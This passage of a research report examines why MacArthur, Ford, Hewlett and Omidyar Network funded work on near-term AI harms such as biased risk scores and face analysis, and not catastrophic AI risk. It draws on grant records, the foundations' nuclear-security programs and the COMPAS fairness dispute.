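Ford also wanted universities to train people for this kind of work. In March 2019 Ford, Hewlett and the think tank New America started the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 colleges and universities to prepare students with technical skills for careers in government, nonprofits and other public-interest work. A graduate might audit welfare software or work on the safety of advanced AI, so the money is hard to assign to either kind of risk.

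Ford and MacArthur also both funded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru started in December 2021 to study AI's harms independently of the big technology companies. Its initial $3.7 million came from a group of donors that also included the Open Society Foundations. Gebru had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until a year earlier, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.) The two foundations were therefore willing to support a research group with no track record, at least when its founder was already well known for work on near-term harms.

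### Omidyar Network and Luminate

In October 2018, Omidyar Network turned its program on governance and citizen engagement into a separate organization, Luminate. This is why the Initiative's evaluators credit Luminate with Omidyar Network's $10 million from 2017. Data & Society lists Luminate among its funders for 2014, four years before the split. Any count of Pierre Omidyar's giving on AI needs to include both organizations without counting the same grant twice.

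The $10 million for the Initiative was a much larger commitment to AI policy than any single AI grant by MacArthur, Ford or Hewlett. Omidyar Network's other AI work was aimed more directly at the people who build technology. In August 2018, it and the Institute for the Future, a California research group, published the Ethical OS, a toolkit to help product teams imagine how others might misuse their inventions. Its eight "risk zones" include disinformation, addiction, surveillance, economic inequality, biased algorithms and criminal users, but not the loss of control over AI.

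The toolkit was meant to make engineers consider harms that had not yet happened, so the omission cannot have come from an objection to speculation as such. But its intended readers were about to release a product, and a list of risks for a start-up selling a dating app or a home camera would naturally stop well short of human extinction. The toolkit is better evidence of who Omidyar Network wanted to reach than of what it thought about advanced AI.

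In October 2018 Omidyar Network joined Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies in the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which offered up to $3.5 million to professors who would build ethics into undergraduate computer science courses. The professors proposed their own teaching materials, so they could have covered catastrophic risk if they thought it important. Grantees therefore had more choice of subject than under the Initiative's network grants, though the challenge funded only teaching.

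Omidyar Network's program later broadened. The organization's *Responsible Technology*, an account from after 2022, describes work on the power of large technology companies, automated decisions, control over personal data, and private messaging. Omidyar Network also says it makes "strategic investments" to promote responsible technology. Investments in companies would not appear in a list of grants, so its grants alone would give an incomplete picture of its spending.

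### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

Hewlett fits the general pattern least. It gave $1 million for AI ethics, compared with $163.6 million for its Cyber Initiative, a ten-year program on cybersecurity policy that began in 2014. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned, counts 344 grants worth $157 million and 74 contracts worth the other $6.6 million.

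Hewlett launched its cybersecurity program with $20 million in 2014, then gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and more than $2.2 million to think tanks that same year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. Hewlett's staff had noticed that governments and companies were spending heavily on security without a clear plan, that few people understood both technology and policy, and that specialists in the two fields sometimes distrusted each other.

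Three years later, Berkman Klein and the MIT Media Lab gave a similar diagnosis of AI in their joint proposal to the Initiative. Hewlett's program and the Initiative both put large sums into a few "anchor" institutions, including MIT, and hoped to create a field of people who could work across disciplines. But Hewlett was building a field about security. It defined cyber policy broadly, including privacy, surveillance and net neutrality, which Ford also funded, and it also supported research on conflict between states.

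Much of this funding had little to do with AI. In December 2018, for example, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018) announced a two-year, $2 million grant from Hewlett for its work on international cybersecurity. Carnegie wanted countries to agree on norms for cyberspace and companies to adopt better security practices, and it promised to raise matching funds. It was one of several think tanks that Hewlett chose for larger, more flexible grants after renewing the program in 2017.

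Another was Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received Hewlett's main AI grants. In November 2019 Hewlett awarded CSET $2 million over two years to study AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics. The project, CyberAI, was to ask what "powerful AI systems" would mean for cybersecurity, and Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* divides the work into four parts:

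- an introduction to how AI and cybersecurity overlap
- AI's present and future uses in cyberattacks
- its present and future uses in defense
- an introduction to "accident risk in cyber operations"

CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research* lists Ben Buchanan, then an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown, as principal investigator. The center also planned to study how much faster and more powerful automation would make cyber operations. Speed matters for accidents because it leaves people less time to notice a program doing something unintended, such as spreading beyond its target network.

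In March 2022 the Hewlett Foundation gave the project another $3 million over three years. The new grant covered how AI might fail when used for cybersecurity, how it affects disinformation, and the danger that other countries' pursuit of AI and cyber weapons would harm strategic stability. Strategic stability usually means that nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first. CSET confirmed that the two grants totaled $5 million over five years.

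These grants are the closest any of the four foundations is known to have come to directly funding work on catastrophic AI risk. An AI system that malfunctions during a confrontation between nuclear powers could contribute to mass death, and studying accidents and strategic stability might help prevent that. But Hewlett did not mention mass death, extinction or the loss of human control in its grant descriptions. A researcher could have done what Hewlett asked by working only on hacking, network defense and disinformation for all five years.

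Open Philanthropy, the main funder of research on existential risk, provided $55 million to start CSET in January 2019, ten months before Hewlett's first grant. Hewlett's staff were therefore willing to support an organization with ties to Open Philanthropy, which suggests that the two groups of funders did not always avoid each other. Hewlett's support does not show that it shared Open Philanthropy's reasons for wanting such a center.

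CSET's $5 million was about 3 percent of the Cyber Initiative's grants. Some of the other grants may also have supported AI research. In November 2014 Hewlett gave Berkeley $15 million to establish the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which was to study "possible security scenarios" and the futures that might follow from them, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley*. The center later started the AI Security Initiative. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes its research on how weaknesses in AI systems could threaten global security, for instance through automated cyberattacks. Hewlett's original five-year grant could have helped build the organization that did this work, but it was not for AI.

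Hewlett's choices are hard to explain by a civil-rights mission, because its largest technology program had a different purpose. In cybersecurity, Hewlett had also accepted several of the practical difficulties of funding work on catastrophic risk. It entered a field with few other donors, paid for research on possible futures, and accepted that the results would be hard to measure. Informing Change observes that few foundations are willing to take such risks.

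Hewlett may have funded cyber policy rather than work on catastrophic AI risk because there was more evidence of the danger. In 2014 governments and companies were already dealing with cyberattacks, while nobody had lost control of an advanced AI system. Alternatively, Hewlett may have left the choice to its grantees. According to Informing Change, it supported organizations across all of cyber policy rather than pursuing particular issues, and gave them a lot of freedom. If few of them wanted to study catastrophic AI risk, Hewlett could have funded almost none of it without making any decision about the subject.

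Hewlett also funded some of the same work on near-term harms as the other foundations. It gave Data & Society $200,000 in June 2022, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Data & Society*, and another $150,000 that August, both for general operations. Another grant paid for the institute's research on how people manipulate online platforms.

Hewlett ended the Cyber Initiative in 2023, as it had planned. Hewlett's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* argues that the field had become strong enough to continue without the initiative. The foundation has since announced a $100 million initiative that includes security risks from AI.

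### Grants on catastrophic risk

The table lists the main AI grants whose amount and purpose appear in the foundations' records or announcements. It leaves out general program budgets, and the MacArthur sums include the smaller project awards.

| Foundation | Grantee | Years awarded | Amount | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacArthur | Partnership on AI | 2017–2022 | $2,555,000 | General support |
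| MacArthur | Data & Society | 2018–2021 | $1,585,000 | General support |
| MacArthur | AI Now | 2017–2019 | $1,565,000 | General support |
| MacArthur | NYU Center on Race, Inequality and the Law | 2021 | $250,000 | General support, including plans for a network on AI and criminal justice |
| Ford | AI Now | 2019 | $250,000 | Policy research on rights and liberties |
| Ford | Partnership on AI | 2019–2020 | $225,000 | Workers' influence on AI |
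| Omidyar Network | The Initiative | 2017 | $10,000,000 | Pooled fund |
| Hewlett | The Initiative | 2017 | $1,000,000 | Pooled fund |
| Hewlett | CSET | 2019–2022 | $5,000,000 | AI and cybersecurity |
| Hewlett | Data & Society | 2022 | $350,000 | General support |

None of these grants was specifically for research on human extinction, mass death or the loss of control over advanced AI. A simple web search also finds no MacArthur or Hewlett grants on such risks, but this is weak evidence because a search can miss a small grant or one with an unexpected description. Only a full search of all four foundations' grant records could establish that they made no such grants between 2017 and 2022.

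Even a full search could easily count a grant twice, because funders and recipients may date it differently. Data & Society lists all four foundations, as well as Luminate, among its funders for 2022, but MacArthur's own list has no award to the institute that year. MacArthur lists a $900,000 grant to the institute in 2020, a year for which Data & Society does not list MacArthur as a funder. Data & Society lists a MacArthur grant for 2021 to 2023, which is probably the same money.

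General support grants are harder to classify. In 2021 MacArthur gave $1.5 million to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that covers threats to humanity from nuclear weapons, climate change and emerging technologies, and let it decide how to use the money. Some of it may have paid for articles about AI disasters, but there is no good way to work out how much. Counting the whole grant as AI funding would clearly be wrong, though leaving it out might slightly understate the total.

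Donors can also label the same work differently. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $25,000 for the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, to help develop AI standards. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* lists this grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Hewlett had given $15 million to start the center, but classified the grant as cybersecurity. A count of AI risk funding based on labels would include the $25,000 and leave out the $15 million, although the smaller grant depended on the center that the larger one had created.

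Even a more generous count would leave catastrophic risk with a small share. All of Hewlett's money for CSET and all of MacArthur's general support for the Partnership on AI total $7.55 million over six years, less than a sixth of Ford's $50 million catalyst fund. Much of that $7.55 million probably paid for work on ordinary cybersecurity, fairness and labor.

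## The view that missions of equality and civil rights decided the framing

One explanation for this small share is that the foundations already worked on justice, inequality and civil rights, and asked how AI would affect those causes rather than comparing AI's risks with each other. If so, nobody at Ford or MacArthur had to reject catastrophic risk, because it fell outside the question their staff were asking.

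MacArthur described its interest in AI this way from the beginning. In January 2017 Sears wrote that the foundation wanted to understand technological changes with a "broad and consequential impact on our programs and the world". One of those programs tried to reduce the number of people in local jails. Someone running it would want to know whether software that scores defendants treats them fairly, and would have little reason to ask whether AI might escape human control. The NetGain partners had approached the internet in much the same way two years earlier.

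### The wording of the strategies

Sears's 2017 list of AI's problems included security and safety. When the MacArthur Foundation updated its technology program's strategy in June 2022, the goal was to "advance equity and justice". Safety no longer appeared, and security appeared only once, next to privacy, as something the internet threatened.

The 2022 strategy presents new technology as part of "an old story about power and how it operates". In this story, companies and public agencies use AI with little oversight, AI amplifies existing prejudice, and the groups that already had the least power suffer most. An AI system that escaped everyone's control would fit the story badly, because no group would be using it against another.

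MacArthur supported "limited efforts" on emerging technologies that might affect society broadly but were still "early in their development", so distance in time alone did not rule out advanced AI. But this money was for exploring the "civil and human rights considerations" of such technologies. MacArthur was therefore restricting the kind of harm, as we would expect if its mission decided the framing.

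The Ford Foundation's strategy from around 2021 is similar. It says that technology is never neutral and that "every innovation can create risks that perpetuate inequality." Ford also wanted civil society to "anticipate and thwart potential harms", so it too was open to harms that had not happened yet. But it was mainly concerned with how unequally people share technology's risks and benefits. A disaster that killed rich and poor alike would hardly fit that concern, although it would be much worse for the poor than any biased algorithm.

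These documents are better evidence of how staff understood their grants than of what caused them. MacArthur first funded AI Now five years before the June 2022 update, and a foundation can write a strategy to fit the grants it is already making. MacArthur's wording also narrowed more than its grants did. It funded the same kinds of organizations in 2017, when safety was still on its list, as in 2022.

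### Ford's turn to inequality

The mission explanation fits Ford best of the four foundations. In June 2015 its president, Darren Walker, announced that all of Ford's grants would go toward reducing economic, racial, gender and other forms of inequality, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Shifts Grant Making to Focus Entirely on Inequality* (2015). In the Ford Foundation's *Toward a New Gospel of Wealth*, Walker wrote that 15 months of reflection had led the foundation to reorganize its work around "the global crisis of inequality".

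Ford's new focus on inequality led it to move away from LGBT rights in the United States, microfinance and religious dialogue, according to the Ford Foundation's *Darren Walker appears on WBUR's "Here and Now"* (2015). If a cause as close to civil rights as LGBT equality could lose priority, a program officer would have struggled to argue for research on human extinction. The order of events also supports this explanation. The civil-rights groups that Ford supported published their principles on big data in 2014, Ford committed itself to inequality in 2015, and its grants to AI Now and the Partnership on AI followed in 2019.

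But Ford's leaders had only recently chosen to focus on inequality, replacing much of the foundation's previous program in little more than a year. That focus can explain why staff chose the AI grants they did, but it doesn't explain why the leaders chose inequality over other large problems or show whether they considered AI when they did.

### MacArthur's Just Imperative

MacArthur made a similar commitment, though it came later and was less exclusive. In *The Just Imperative*, Stasch (2018) wrote that the foundation's mission was a "more just, verdant, and peaceful" world. As president, she had told her staff to "lead with a commitment to justice" in everything from hiring to grantmaking. Most of the framework concerned the people MacArthur employed, bought from and invested with. When making grants, staff were to support a wide range of organizations and help correct "historic and structural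 inequities".

Staff worked out the framework over the year before June 2018, so it cannot have shaped Sears's list or the decision to help form the Partnership on AI. But it could explain why the technology strategy had become so focused on equity by 2022. By August 2019 every program was trying to align its decisions with the framework, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Just Imperative* (2019). Two years later Stasch's successor, John Palfrey, went further, saying that the framework "demands that we center racial and ethnic equity in all that we do" (*John Palfrey Remarks at the City Club of Chicago Luncheon*, 2021).

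MacArthur's climate program kept its goal of cutting greenhouse gases and added grantees such as the Partnership for Southern Equity and the Just Transition Fund. The commitment to justice changed who received the money and which questions they worked on, but the foundation still funded work on a global danger. It could have treated catastrophic AI risk the same way, for example by paying for a more diverse group of researchers to study it.

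### The people who ran the programs

A foundation's mission affects its grants partly through the people it hires. Eric Sears, who led the MacArthur Foundation's technology program, had previously worked at Amnesty International USA and Human Rights First, according to the foundation's *Eric Sears*. At Amnesty he ran a campaign to reform US counterterrorism policy and helped create a program on preventing and responding to crises. MacArthur described its technology program as strengthening "civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age".

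Someone with Sears's background would probably know more civil-rights lawyers than AI safety researchers, and would find the lawyers' proposals easier to judge. But his career is weak evidence that the staff determined the framing, because a foundation that had already decided to treat AI as a rights issue would look for someone like him to run the program. He also became vice chair of the Partnership on AI, whose members included the Future of Humanity Institute, so he had at least some opportunity to hear about catastrophic risk.

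### MacArthur's work on nuclear weapons

MacArthur had funded work to prevent nuclear war since the 1980s, so its mission of justice did not rule out work on catastrophic risk.

Benedict, Platz and Schlater recall in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that MacArthur's work in the field began with a board member, Jerry Wiesner, who wanted to reduce the risk and number of nuclear weapons when the world had about 70,000 of them. Few young people were entering the field after the Vietnam War. MacArthur paid for fellowships at major universities and for research by journalists, activists and independent analysts. Wiesner hoped that newcomers would ask established scholars "rude questions".

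Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security program from 1991 to 2005, says Stanford's center for international security was "a tiny little program" when the foundation began supporting it. She also credits MacArthur's grantees with helping develop the idea behind the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States helped Russia dismantle nuclear weapons after the Cold War. She has an obvious interest in the reputation of MacArthur's program and may overstate its influence, but there is less reason to doubt her account of how it began.

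MacArthur renewed the commitment shortly before it took up AI, when its board formally endorsed Nuclear Challenges in December 2015. It was one of a few "Big Bets", large programs with a time limit. In *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation called nuclear detonations "an existential threat to life on earth" and counted the program among its work on "planetary and human survival". It had already awarded more than $443 million for peace and security. Sears published his list of AI's problems only 13 months after the board's decision, so MacArthur was plainly willing to talk about human extinction at the time.

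MacArthur also funded such work. One of its programs aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons, and eliminate existing stocks. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), which MacArthur commissioned, counts 228 grants under the program, worth $100.8 million, between October 2014 and June 2020. That is almost 18 times what MacArthur gave the Partnership on AI, AI Now and Data & Society between 2017 and 2022.

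MacArthur was also one of the largest private funders in the field. By its own estimate, it provided about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. Longview, a philanthropic organization that later began making nuclear grants, traces this figure to ORS Impact, which put the field at $81 million. Longview also cites an index in which MacArthur provided 54 percent of $51.9 million in funding in 2018. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) gives a lower estimate of about $15 million out of $47 million a year, or 32 percent. The estimates probably differ because they cover different years and count different grants, but MacArthur's share is about a third or more in all of them.

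### Why MacArthur left

At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to end its nuclear grants, and it announced the decision in February 2021. It promised $30 million in "capstone" grants to ease the transition. Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the program, wrote that the last payments would go out at the end of 2023 and the program would close in mid-2024.

The stated reason for closing the program was that it was unlikely to reach its goals. MacArthur had hoped for a stronger system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and an agreement on weapons material by 2030. ORS Impact found that grantees had developed credible policies and kept governments talking to each other. But the United States had withdrawn from several agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal, and the system was weaker than when the program began. ORS Impact saw no "clear line of sight" to the 2025 goal unless conditions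 improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater give this as the reason for the closure in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*.

None of this shows that MacArthur had come to think nuclear war less important. Kalionzes and Schlater still called it "an existential issue" after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Changing with the World Around Us*, Palfrey wrote that nuclear risk would persist after the program ended and left open the possibility of new work on it. MacArthur was also closing its other Big Bets, including the one on criminal justice, which was much closer to its commitment to justice than the nuclear program was.

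A missed target is a good reason to replace a strategy, but it doesn't fully explain why MacArthur left a field it had supported for decades before setting the target. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it "puzzling" that the board did not adjust its goals instead. The association had a stake in the decision, since it had an annual budget of $1.6 million and was receiving $400,000 from MacArthur. But ORS Impact had also identified several opportunities for further work, such as helping to dispose of Japan's plutonium and managing the risks of new reactors.

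Changes in personnel may have mattered. Palfrey had recently become president, and the lead nuclear program officer had left for another foundation. Wiesner's interest had helped start the nuclear work, which may have had no comparable advocate by 2020.

### Hewlett and Ford

Hewlett's nuclear program was smaller and shorter. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) counts 128 grants worth $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014. More than half the money went to five organizations, including the Carnegie Endowment, the Ploughshares Fund and Stanford.

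Security had never been central to Hewlett's main programs, and ORS Impact describes Hewlett's entry into the field as "opportunistic". In 2007 four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world without nuclear weapons. Barack Obama then won the presidency and made nuclear security a priority, and Hewlett saw a chance for quick progress. Its grantees helped organize the campaign for New START, an arms-control treaty with Russia that the US Senate approved in 2010.

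Hewlett had always intended its nuclear initiative to be temporary but had not set an end date. When it left, other nuclear funders found the exit "abrupt and opaque" and complained that Hewlett had not involved them in the decision. Hewlett opened its much larger Cyber Initiative the same year.

Ford may also have had a nuclear program. An opinion article in The Hill lists Ford and Hewlett among several foundations that had left the field, and suggests they had lost faith in gradual disarmament. The article is weak evidence that Ford had such a program, and even weaker evidence of why it left.

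MacArthur's and Hewlett's nuclear grants rule out the simplest version of the mission explanation, because both foundations could fund work to prevent a global catastrophe without first showing that it was a problem of equality or civil rights. Hewlett did so even though security was outside its main programs. MacArthur could justify its grants by the word "peaceful" in its mission.

### Two ways to read the nuclear grants

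The foundations may have been willing to work on catastrophic risk only where they could find experts to fund, treaties to defend and officials to persuade. They could find all three in nuclear policy. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had been in force since 1970, and ORS Impact could check progress by counting warheads and nuclear-armed countries. AI had no such treaty in 2017, and it was not clear what to count. On this reading, the foundations did not object to catastrophic risk as a subject and might have funded work on AI's catastrophic risks once the field looked more like arms control.

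Hewlett's history fits this reading well, because it entered the nuclear field when prominent people were already calling for action. MacArthur's history fits less well. In the 1980s it helped create a strong field, rather than waiting for one to form, by supporting students and small university centers. The Future of Humanity Institute and the few similar groups active in 2016 could have benefited from the same kind of support. But Wiesner was responding to 70,000 weapons that already existed. MacArthur's earlier conduct suggests that a lack of grantees would not have stopped it from funding AI safety, though the lack of an existing danger might have.

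MacArthur could also have approached catastrophic AI risk through its nuclear program. ORS Impact warned in 2020 that recent technology might make an accidental nuclear launch more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide or leading a country to believe it was under attack. ORS Impact did not name AI, but its concern was close to what Hewlett was then paying CSET to study. MacArthur could have funded such work without accepting any claims about superintelligent machines, and it already had staff who understood nuclear weapons.

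On the second reading, the large foundations were moving away from catastrophic risks just as AI became an issue. Hewlett made its last nuclear grants in 2014, Ford committed itself to inequality in 2015, and MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field in 2020. The political mood also favored this shift. In *You Never Give Me Your Money*, Callahan (2018) observed that foundations set up emergency funds for causes such as abortion access and civil liberties within weeks of Donald Trump's election in 2016, while big funders neglected peace groups. The Initiative opened two months after that election.

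Other donors moved toward nuclear work. Longview, concerned about threats to humanity's long-term future, began considering nuclear grants in December 2021 because MacArthur was leaving. Toma expected Longview to give about $10 million a year, enough to replace most of the lost money. Donors who worried about existential risk from AI tended to see nuclear war as a related problem. If MacArthur's leaders had seen the connection too, their decision to leave the nuclear field would suggest that they had lost interest in such dangers more broadly.

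Neither MacArthur nor Hewlett was retreating from security when it made its first AI policy grants in 2017, however, so the second reading is wrong about the dates. MacArthur was in the middle of a nuclear program that spent about $18 million a year, whereas it had earlier averaged less than $15 million a year on all its peace and security work. Hewlett had left the nuclear field, but it was spending several times as much on cybersecurity, including research on conflict between states.

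This view is more plausible for 2021 and 2022, though the evidence is still mixed. In July 2021, five months after announcing its exit from nuclear funding, MacArthur awarded about $80 million for racial and ethnic justice. It had raised that money by selling bonds in response to the pandemic and racial inequity, according to its *$80 Million To Advance Racial and Ethnic Justice*, so the money was not redirected from the nuclear budget.

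The capstone grants do not show equity crowding out nuclear security either. One of their four aims was to bring a more diverse group of people into the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field* reports that an initial $2.7 million went to this work. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that $9.2 million from the same round went to organizations that kept up discussions about nuclear weapons.

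A narrower version of the mission explanation fits MacArthur better than either reading alone. On this account, the mission that mattered was the technology program's, which was much narrower than the foundation's. MacArthur had one program for preventing nuclear catastrophe and another for technology and rights, and it gave AI to the second. Sears's colleagues in the nuclear program could worry about human survival without affecting his grants. This would also explain why MacArthur could call one danger existential but leave existential risk out of its AI strategy, apparently without anyone having to defend the difference.

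### Records that could settle the question

MacArthur's board papers would be the best evidence. When the foundation chose its Big Bets, staff may have given the board a list of alternatives. If AI was on that list and staff advised against it because there were no treaties or experienced grantees, the first reading would be much stronger. Papers from 2020 might show whether the board compared nuclear work with racial justice or considered only the nuclear program's chances of success. If both sets of papers mention AI only as a civil-rights issue, or not at all, the question of catastrophic risk from AI probably never reached the board.

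Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Sears and the former nuclear staff would know whether their programs ever discussed AI, and who decided that AI belonged with technology and rights. But people may remember those conversations differently now that AI is much more capable. Emails and rejected letters of inquiry from 2015 to 2020 would be more reliable, especially any proposal on AI and nuclear weapons that one program passed to the other.

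## The view that documented harms were the better case for funding

Even a foundation with no particular mission might have preferred near-term harms in 2017, because there was better evidence for them. Journalists and researchers had measured some of these harms. The victims were identifiable people, and lawyers could sometimes help them under existing law, as the ACLU soon did over Facebook's job advertisements. The case for working on catastrophic risk rested on arguments about systems that nobody had built. A program officer could show a board a new city ordinance or a corrected product, but would have struggled to show that a grant had prevented a catastrophe.

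### The events of 2016

Etulain and colleagues list several events that took place while the founders were planning the Initiative. All but one, the creation of the Partnership on AI, involved some kind of damage. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported racial bias in software that courts used to assess defendants. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, died in the first fatal crash of its kind. Misinformation spread on social media during Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union and during the US presidential election.

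These events closely match the three areas the MIT Media Lab announced for the Initiative's first grants: media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The previous year's news probably influenced that list. But the evaluators mention the events as background, without claiming that they determined the choice, and each area has another possible origin. For example, Knight had long supported journalism, and the Media Lab was already running the Moral Machine.

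The evidence of harm was also much stronger in some areas than in others. Misinformation had clearly spread in 2016, but it was much harder to tell how many votes it had changed. Gordon Pennycook, a researcher at the University of Regina whose work the Initiative later funded, told Etulain and colleagues that his study of fake news was "one of the first ever studies" on the subject. The Initiative was paying people to gather evidence that this field still lacked.

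The work on vehicles fits the explanation even less well. The Autopilot crash raised practical questions about what the system could detect and whether drivers were paying attention. The Moral Machine's dilemmas had little to do with either question. The argument from evidence is strongest in criminal justice.

### Risk scores in Broward County

Broward County, Florida, used a risk score called COMPAS when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The score ran from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, which sold it, labeled scores up to 4 as low-risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the score. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them with court and jail records by name and date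 of birth. They counted a person as having reoffended if a new offense within two years led to a jail booking.

The main comparison covered 7,214 people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. In a separate analysis that adjusted for earlier crimes, later offenses, age and gender, black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

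ProPublica's *Machine Bias* also illustrated its figures by comparing Brisha Borden, a black teenager with a high risk score, with Vernon Prater, a white man with a low one. Borden had not faced any new charges, while Prater was serving eight years in prison for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. A civil-rights lawyer or a foundation's board could understand this comparison quickly.

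Northpointe, later renamed equivant, rejected the accusation. Its *Response to ProPublica* blames several statistical errors for "a false conclusion of racial bias". The company's main defense was that a high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Northpointe also complained that the reporters had ignored the difference in how often the two groups reoffended. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that their statistical analysis had accounted for it.

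ProPublica's COMPAS data had a flaw that no one pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had excluded people they could not follow for two years but mistakenly kept 998 who had reoffended. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent but barely changes the error rates behind the accusation of bias. A more basic problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. If the police were quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the data would exaggerate how often black people reoffended.

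### Why the errors had to be unequal

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers because they measured different things. Northpointe measured how often people with a given score reoffended. A score is calibrated if that rate is the same for every group. ProPublica measured how often the score was wrong about people who reoffended and about people who didn't. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score will have different error rates for them unless it predicts perfectly.

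Suppose a risk score has only two levels, and in both group A and group B, 60 percent of high-risk people and 20 percent of low-risk people reoffend. The score is then perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that half of group A reoffends overall, compared with 30 percent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 30 |
| People with high scores | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
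| People with low scores | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders with high scores (false positives) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with low scores (false negatives) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Group A has more people in the high-risk category, and 40 percent of the people in that category never reoffend. Someone in group A who never reoffends is therefore about four times as likely to get a high score as their counterpart in group B, although nobody has treated the two groups differently.

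Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60 percent. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they must also differ in FPR, FNR or both. In the Broward data, p was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

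*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. The only exceptions are when the groups reoffend at the same rate or when prediction is perfect. A score can come close to meeting both kinds of fairness only if one of these conditions nearly holds, so a cleverer formula would not have made COMPAS fair in both ways.

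A court could still equalize one kind of error. In the example, it could bring group A's false positives down to group B's level by randomly giving low scores to 57 of group A's 75 high-risk people. But about 48 percent of the people scored low-risk in group A would then reoffend, compared with 20 percent in group B, so judges would have good reason to read the same score differently for each group.

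Unequal errors in risk scores matter because defendants are punished for them. Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of people in the two groups who don't reoffend differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a 12-month addition would make sentences for black defendants who never reoffend about two and a half months longer, on average, than for white defendants who never reoffend.

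The dispute over COMPAS supports the argument for funding documented harms because the evidence was public. ProPublica released its data, so Northpointe's defenders, Chouldechova and Barenstein could all check the claims, and researchers made progress within a year. But the dispute also weakens the argument, because measurement could not settle whether COMPAS was unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A foundation that funded work on risk scores still had to decide which errors mattered most, and it could not count on a technical fix.

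### Face analysis and skin type

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, found a problem that looked easier to fix. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two of the usual test collections were 80 and 86 percent light-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

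| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The table gives error rates. Overall, the products were right between 88 and 94 percent of the time, which could have hidden the gap from anyone who looked only at the average. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistently good and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women.

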